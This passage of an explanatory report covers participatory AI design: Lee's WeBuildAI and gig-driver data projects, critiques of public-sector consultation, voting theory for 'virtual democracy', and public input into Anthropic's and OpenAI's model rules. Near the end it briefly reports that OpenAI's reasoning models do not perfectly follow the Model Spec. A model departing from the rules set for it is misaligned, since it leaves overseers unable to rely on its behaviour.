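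Lee and her collaborators then turned to data that workers could pool. *Supporting Gig Worker Needs and Advancing Policy Through Worker-Centered Data-Sharing* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) addresses how platforms withhold information and leave workers isolated. Sharing data could reduce both problems, but it does not by itself oblige a company to change, so workers still need an organisation or regulator that can act on what they find.

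### From drivers to lawmakers

In *Data Probes as Boundary Objects for Technology Policy Design*, Zhang, Rana and colleagues (2024) showed drivers' charts to people with some influence over the law. They interviewed 12, including driver-organisers, litigators, people who inform policy, and one lawmaker. Lee was again a co-author, as was Veena Dubal, a law professor who studies gig work.

They wanted to use charts because policymakers tend to value data over anecdotes, and companies hold most of the data. Zhang and colleagues describe a case in Seattle, where researchers working for the city found that drivers earned an average of $9.73 an hour after expenses. A study sponsored by Uber and Lyft, released the same day, put median earnings at $23.25 an hour. The city's researchers replied that the higher figure included tips, left out time spent waiting for a request, and underestimated drivers'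 costs. Legislators could not have told from the two figures alone which was more accurate.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that data probes could help outsiders understand the companies' practices, help different groups work together and support collective action by drivers. They also warn of risks to workers who share their data. Only one participant was a lawmaker, so the study offers better evidence of what advocates would like to show legislators than of what would persuade them. It explored how charts might help people make policy, but legislators kept the power to pass laws.

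In New York City, the taxi regulator obtained records from four companies, and researchers used them to show that drivers were earning less than the minimum wage. The New York Taxi Workers Alliance, a drivers' organisation, then won the first time-based minimum pay for gig workers. This result did not come from Lee's project, but it suggests that data have most effect when a regulator can demand them and organised workers can press for a response.

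### Lee's reply to the charge

Lee conceded part of the criticism before Sloane and colleagues made it. In 2019 she and her co-authors wrote that a tool alone does not empower everyone equally, and that lack of time, money or contact details keeps some people out. She has since looked beyond the design tool to workers' data, regulation and government purchasing. Her 2025 papers include *Regulating Algorithmic Management*, on scheduling software and the law, and *Data and Technology for Equitable Public Administration*, on city employees.

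This reply answers some of the criticisms better than others. Lee's projects paid their participants. Students and professors received $80 each for a session and drivers $90, or $32 to $45 an hour, well above the $10 an hour paid in the 2019 study. It would also be hard to argue that the driver studies made a harmful system look legitimate, since they gave drivers a way to document their complaints and produced nothing that Uber could present as participatory.

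The criticism that participants were merely consulted is harder to dismiss. The professors and students put their views directly into models, but no one used those models to make decisions. The drivers and policy advocates gave views for researchers to interpret, which Lee would call mediated participation. By this measure, the later projects gave people less control over an algorithm than WeBuildAI did, but they had the advantage of reaching people with some leverage of their own, such as organisers and litigators.

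Government purchasing is a promising place to apply such leverage, because most public agencies buy their AI from private companies. Lee helped to organise a workshop on the subject for CHI 2025, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. In their proposal, *Emerging Practices in Participatory AI Design in Public Sector Innovation* (Saxena, Chambers and colleagues, 2025), the organisers write that there is "limited evidence" that participatory design leads to responsible AI, and they warn of "pseudo-participation". They planned to discuss contract clauses that would require vendors to hold public consultations, co-design sessions or community workshops.

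Such a clause could change who is consulted, and it would apply before a city had paid for a finished product. But a vendor could hold every required workshop and still ignore the results. Saxena and colleagues recognise that headcounts are a weak measure of success and point to Boston, where officials documented how feedback had changed project plans. Amsterdam requires vendors to show how they will engage citizens, but the city was still testing its approach when Saxena and colleagues wrote.

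### The legibility trap

Devansh Saxena, who organised the workshop with Lee, has since co-written a much more pessimistic paper, *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026). They argue that better records of participation will not solve the problem, because keeping records is part of it. They call this the "legibility trap". An agency can account only for what it has recorded, and it fixes the categories of its records before it meets the public. Comments about data security fit those categories, but a demand to abandon the system, which would constrain the agency most, does not.

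Pandey and Saxena examined 22 documents about three American cases. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, officials use an algorithm to score the risk that a child is being mistreated. The county said community engagement had been a priority and counted six meetings about the project. The outside stakeholders named in its evaluation were mostly professionals, such as caseworkers, service providers and a judge. Families whose data the algorithm uses do not appear as participants in any of the documents. WeBuildAI also relied on pantry staff to speak for clients, but a family under investigation has far more at stake than a pantry client.

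In Detroit, the police signed a contract for facial recognition in 2017 without public input or the city council's approval. Residents campaigned against it, and the activist Tawana Petty told the council that the city was using a racially biased technology against its Black residents. The council extended the contract in 2020. A law passed in 2021 required a hearing and a vote before the police could acquire new surveillance technology, but it let the police bypass the council in emergencies and decide what counted as one.

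Oakland, California, did better. Its council must approve surveillance technology before the city acquires it, and must first consider the advice of a privacy commission that is independent of the police. Pandey and Saxena identify four conditions that made the difference:

- a legal power to refuse that existed before any consultation began
- a review body outside the agency
- a burden of proof on the agency
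- yearly reports on compliance

Organised residents had won these conditions through politics. Early participatory design in Scandinavia had similar support from trade unions.

Even Oakland's system struggled. The commission consisted of nine volunteers with no full-time staff, and according to a lawsuit, the police and the city attorney's office failed to provide documents the commission had requested. The commission can only advise, so only the elected council can refuse.

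The four conditions come from one city, so it is impossible to tell which mattered most. Pandey and Saxena's interpretation of Detroit is also open to dispute. They say the council reduced a protest against racial injustice to a preference about policing. But one councilman said that victims of crime wanted every available tool, and an elected council can understand an objection and still vote against it. Official documents are better evidence of what an agency chose to record than of why it acted.

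None of Lee's projects gave participants a power to refuse like the one in Oakland's law. WeBuildAI's participants could not stop the charity's software supplier from adopting a simpler tool, and students could not block an admissions policy.

### A ledger of participation

In *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026), Mushkani, who compiled the catalogue of 131 projects, proposes a technical remedy called a "participation ledger". It would permanently record who contributed what to a public-sector AI project, on what terms, and which changes followed. The design draws on documents from four urban planning projects.

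Suppose residents complain that an image generator leaves wheelchair ramps out of its pictures of a new park. Developers correct the fault, and the ledger links the complaint to the correction and to a test that anyone can repeat. If a later version fails the test, a community representative can use a "capability voucher" to pause that function. As long as the test remains useful, the residents who supplied it can earn credits, which may lead to payment.

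A ledger could have helped the participants at 412 Food Rescue. A saved test might have checked whether the algorithm still ranked a pantry in a poor area above a slightly nearer one in a richer area. The volunteers who cared about poverty could then have found out that the tool in use, as Food Rescue Hero describes it, no longer factors in poverty.

So far Mushkani has checked that the record format works and has planned trials, but has not shown that a ledger changes how an organisation behaves. Pandey and Saxena's argument also applies to the ledger. They expect more detailed logs to leave out the same objections, and the view that a system should not exist cannot be written as a test of its behaviour.

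The vouchers partly meet that objection because they let people stop something. However, they work only within limits that the organisation has accepted, and an organisation that adopts them voluntarily could later drop them. Mushkani suggests writing them into procurement requirements, which would connect the ledger to the contract clauses that Lee's workshop set out to discuss. A vendor that had agreed to such a clause would have to switch off the function when the community's representative used a voucher.

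## Can this approach align AI with the values of a whole group?

A community that can stop an AI system still has to decide what it wants the system to do, and its members may disagree. This is partly a question of alignment, which means making an AI system act on the intended goals or values, though definitions differ on whose intentions count.

*Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2024), a research review, quotes a definition of alignment by Terry and colleagues. By their definition, an aligned AI produces the outcomes that its "creator and/or user" intended, without side effects that harm individuals, groups or society. Other people should be protected from harm, but they have no part in choosing the outcomes.

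On her website, Lee says she developed her ideas on procedural justice to address "the misalignment between AI assumptions and stakeholder priorities". A ride-assignment system that did exactly what Uber wanted would be aligned with its creator, but it would be misaligned in Lee's sense if it ignored what drivers cared about.

In September 2024 Lee and three colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin ran a half-day workshop called *Human-AI Alignment*. In their announcement, they wrote about aligning AI with "human intentions and values" without specifying which humans they meant, and said that each discipline tends to study one aspect of the problem in isolation.

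Lee takes no position on catastrophic AI risk on her website, and her use of "alignment" does not imply one. Much of the worry about such risk concerns systems that fail to do what their designers specified. WeBuildAI avoids that problem because it adds up points by a fixed formula, but deciding what to specify is difficult when people disagree.

### Letting models vote

In WeBuildAI, a model of each person votes on their behalf. Kahng, Lee and colleagues call this "virtual democracy" and study its mathematics in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (2019). They built on *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), which used 18 million answers, collected from 1.3 million people, to questions about whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. That system merged everyone's models into one beforehand because a car must decide in a split second, but a food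 charity has more time, so Kahng and colleagues could let every model vote on every donation.

A model's vote may differ from that of the person it represents. WeBuildAI's models sometimes mispredicted people's choices, and each had to rank hundreds of organisations. Kahng and colleagues wanted a voting rule that would usually give the same result with imperfect models as with the people themselves.

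They describe the errors with a formula called the Mallows model. If a predicted ranking and the person's true ranking disagree about the order of d pairs of options, the probability of that prediction is

P = φᵈ / Z

Here φ is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher for less accurate models, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. With three options and φ = 0.5, a model gets the whole ranking right 38% of the time and exactly backwards 5% of the time.

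The main theorem shows that the models' errors are unlikely to reverse the order of two options if their average Borda scores, calculated from people's true rankings, are far enough apart. For n voters and any small number ε, there is a gap beyond which the chance of a reversal is at most εⁿ, a bound that shrinks exponentially as voters are added. The models only need to do better than guessing, although less accurate models require a larger gap.

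The theorem does not specify how large the gap must be for a group of 23 people. Kahng and colleagues also ran simulations with 100 voters and 40 options, and saw no reversals when φ was 0.3 or less. With noisier models, options with a small gap between them did reverse order, but reversals quickly became rarer as the gap grew.

Some of the theorem's assumptions fit WeBuildAI imperfectly. The theorem counts all voters equally, but WeBuildAI weighted staff models heavily, so an error in one of them did more damage. The theorem also assumes that each model's errors are independent, but all the trained models shared the linear formula's blind spot for medium-sized organisations, and errors that many models share do not cancel out.

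The theorem also assumes that each person has a stable true ranking. A developer of another resource-allocation system told Delgado and colleagues that many stakeholders' priorities had changed a lot by the end of the process. Someone might start out wanting resources nearby, then begin to consider poverty after seeing it in the comparisons. Such a change may be a sign of good deliberation, but a model trained on all the answers would blend the earlier view with the later one.

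Kahng and colleagues also prove that a large family of other voting rules lacks the Borda rule's protection. These rules follow the majority's preference between each pair of options whenever those preferences form a consistent ranking. Suppose 60 people rank A first and B second, while 40 rank B first and A last, so a majority prefers A. If the models of 15 of the 60 mistakenly swap A and B, B wins by 55 votes to 45. The other 40 people's models are unlikely to offset these errors, since a model rarely swaps a first choice with a last.

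The Borda rule avoids this upset by choosing B in the first place. With ten options, B gets 840 points from the true rankings and A gets 540. Although the theorem shows that prediction errors seldom change the Borda rule's answer when the gap is large, it does not show that the answer is right. Here, 60 of the 100 people would have preferred A.

### Choosing among other people's options

In *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, Robertson and Salehi (2020) argue that ranking a fixed set of options is a poor way to take part in a decision. Their example is San Francisco, where families ranked public schools and an algorithm assigned places to satisfy those rankings as far as possible. The school district introduced the system in 2011, hoping for fairer access and more diverse classrooms. In 2018 it voted to redesign the system because schools were still heavily segregated.

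The city had 72 elementary schools, and some parents did not have time to research them. Parents relied on their social networks, and well-off white parents said their peers strongly preferred a few schools. Families without a car could not use a distant school that had no bus route. A council of African American parents wanted good programmes in their own neighbourhoods, but parents could not ask for that by ranking the existing schools. According to Robertson and Salehi, the schools would have remained segregated even if every child had received their first choice.

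They propose letting families weigh factors such as distance and language programmes. They also propose letting families influence the algorithm's rules, and cite WeBuildAI as an example. They accept that collecting preferences can build trust where people have fairly equal power and resources.

WeBuildAI answers part of the objection. Its factors came from interviews with stakeholders, and Lee and colleagues planned an online version in which participants could comment on the factors, the list of stakeholders and the measures of success. But somebody who thought the charity should help start a pantry in a neighbourhood without one could not say so by comparing two recipients. They could get the idea considered only by discussing it with the people who control the budget.

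### Majorities that always win

With two options, the Borda rule is the same as majority rule, because each voter gives one point to their favourite and none to the other. Suppose 100 people with equal votes face 100 such decisions, and the same 60 always disagree with the same 40. The 60 win every time, and the votes of the other 40 never change the result, even if nobody cheats and every model is perfectly accurate.

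*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) studied a related problem in the self-driving car system, which averages people's weights into a single model. It considered two groups, with everyone in a group holding the same values, and measured how often the minority got its way when the groups disagreed. Even when everyone voted honestly, the minority won less often than its share of the voters, and it won even less often as the groups' values diverged.

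The model represents each group's values as an arrow. A minority of 40% wins about 37% of the disputes when the arrows are at right angles and about 26% when they are 150 degrees apart. If people can misreport their values, the majority can always exaggerate enough to pull the average back to exactly its own position. The two sides do not always settle into stable strategies, but when they do, the majority wins every dispute.

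These proofs do not cover WeBuildAI, which combines rankings instead of averaging weights. When there are hundreds of organisations to choose from, the Borda rule also gives a minority some influence through second and third choices. However, Feffer and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that the rule would not necessarily prevent strategic voting. Lee and her co-authors doubted that anyone would gain from a dishonest model, but said this still needed testing in practice.

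One remedy is to pick a person at random for each decision and follow their model. The 40 people would then win about 40 of the 100 decisions, and nobody would have a reason to lie. Economists have found this method unattractive because it leaves so much to chance and ignores everyone else's view in each decision. It seems more acceptable for assigning a bread delivery than for setting a rule about whom a car should hit.

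*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) better suits a service that makes the same kind of decision many times a day. It tests voting rules that aim to give each group its fair share of influence over a series of decisions. A simple rule of this kind divides a group's votes by one more than the number of decisions it has already won. The group of 60 wins the first decision by 60 to 40. Its votes then count as 30, so the group of 40 wins the second. After 100 decisions, the group of 60 has won 60 and the group of 40 has won 40.

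The experiment in that paper applied such rules to virtual democracy, using data from the self-driving car dilemmas. A single model trained on everyone's combined answers appeared to favour majority opinions, which supports Lee's choice to keep the individual models separate. Replacing the Borda rule with a proportional one would be a fairly small change to WeBuildAI, but it would not guarantee a fair result, because a minority could win its 40 decisions on matters it cared little about.

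Lee and colleagues had not tested their system on a polarised group. They thought that voting might be the only way for such a group to reach a decision, but that people might first need a public forum to discuss their differences. Feffer and colleagues also recommend discussion, and they doubt that any voting rule can reconcile conflicting values by itself.

### Preferences that should not count

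A proportional rule protects minorities, but it would also give a group of bigots a proportional share of decisions. Lee and colleagues recognised that some participants might hold opinions that are "not socially acceptable". Drawing on the philosopher John Rawls's idea of public reason, they suggested that people could shape an algorithm only within limits that everyone can justify to one another through shared principles.

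The researchers had already applied a limit of this sort when they left out factors that might have revealed clients' race. This was sensible, but a participant who wanted to avoid Black neighbourhoods could still have weighted travel time heavily, since those neighbourhoods were far from the donors. Nobody could have identified that motive from the model, because a volunteer with little petrol money might have chosen the same weight.

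Public reason also needs someone to set the limits. Lee and her co-authors left this to future work, writing that researchers would have to "devise an ethical way to determine the boundaries of participation". If the organisation running the algorithm sets the limits, it takes back some of the power it had shared. Anti-discrimination law would be a better starting point because the organisation does not write it, but it would settle only the clearest cases.

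### From food donations to chatbots

Lee and colleagues warned that their method had worked with only eight to ten factors that people could understand, and that an algorithm with hundreds would need new techniques. Applying the method to a general-purpose language model is harder still, because the Borda rule needs a list of options to rank and a chatbot can write almost anything in reply to almost any request.

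It is also unclear who should vote. In *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) ask whether everyone is a stakeholder when an AI system is open to the public. They interviewed 12 people with indirect ties to AI, including activists and people whose data had helped to train it. Such people can have strong interests in a system without having dealt with its developer. No company has a contact list for everyone its chatbot affects, whereas 412 Food Rescue could email its contacts.

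AI companies have instead asked samples of the public what rules a model should follow. In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. About 1,000 Americans voted on rules for a chatbot and could propose their own. The researchers favoured rules that had support across groups with different opinions, which protected minorities more than a simple vote count would have. They trained an experimental model on the resulting list, but Anthropic still decided what to do with its products.

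OpenAI ran a larger international exercise on its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All had to be able to read English. Each participant ranked four possible responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts on which opinions might differ, and explained their choices.

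OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with participants' about 80% of the time. This is limited evidence that participants endorsed the Model Spec, because OpenAI chose the prompts and generated the responses, and participants did not review the whole document. Some groups may also have disagreed much more often than the average. OpenAI focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for later research.

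Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements with the Model Spec into proposed changes, which OpenAI then reviewed internally. The company adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI accepted a change on political content for broad audiences, but not changes on erotica or on political content tailored to particular people.

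OpenAI had a reasonable concern about tailored political content. Participants compared responses to one prompt at a time, so they had little reason to think about the effects of sending millions of such messages. The company in effect applied a limit like the one Lee and colleagues proposed, but it did so on its own. It did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. It acknowledged that the process, which in Lee's terms was mediated participation, might lack legitimacy because so many of its parts were automated.

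OpenAI also asked participants to rate six criteria for a good response from −10 to 10 and let them write their own criteria. According to OpenAI's alignment blog, nobody else saw the criteria a participant wrote. A good new idea therefore couldn't win support from others, unlike in Anthropic's experiment. Robertson and Salehi's objection applies here in a milder form, because people could add options only for themselves.

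OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment as a way "to help keep humanity in control" of how AI behaves. But the company's rules give the public a smaller role. In 2025, OpenAI said it was less likely to adopt public proposals for changing its highest-ranking rules. In its October 2026 announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it made faithfulness to human intent the foundation of the Model Spec, but only within firm boundaries the company sets.

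Even if everyone agreed on the rules, a language model might not always follow them, and OpenAI concedes that its reasoning models do not do so perfectly. WeBuildAI did not have this problem. A company that used Lee's approach for a language model would have to agree on the rules with stakeholders and then check that the trained model followed them.

Individual models might help with the checking. Lee and colleagues suggested using them to audit an algorithm from each group's point of view, which does not require the developer to give up control. For example, a union could build models of its members' views on scheduling and check how often a chatbot's proposed rotas matched them. This seems a more realistic use of the method for general-purpose AI than having millions of models vote on every reply. The union would still need some way to make the developer respond, however.
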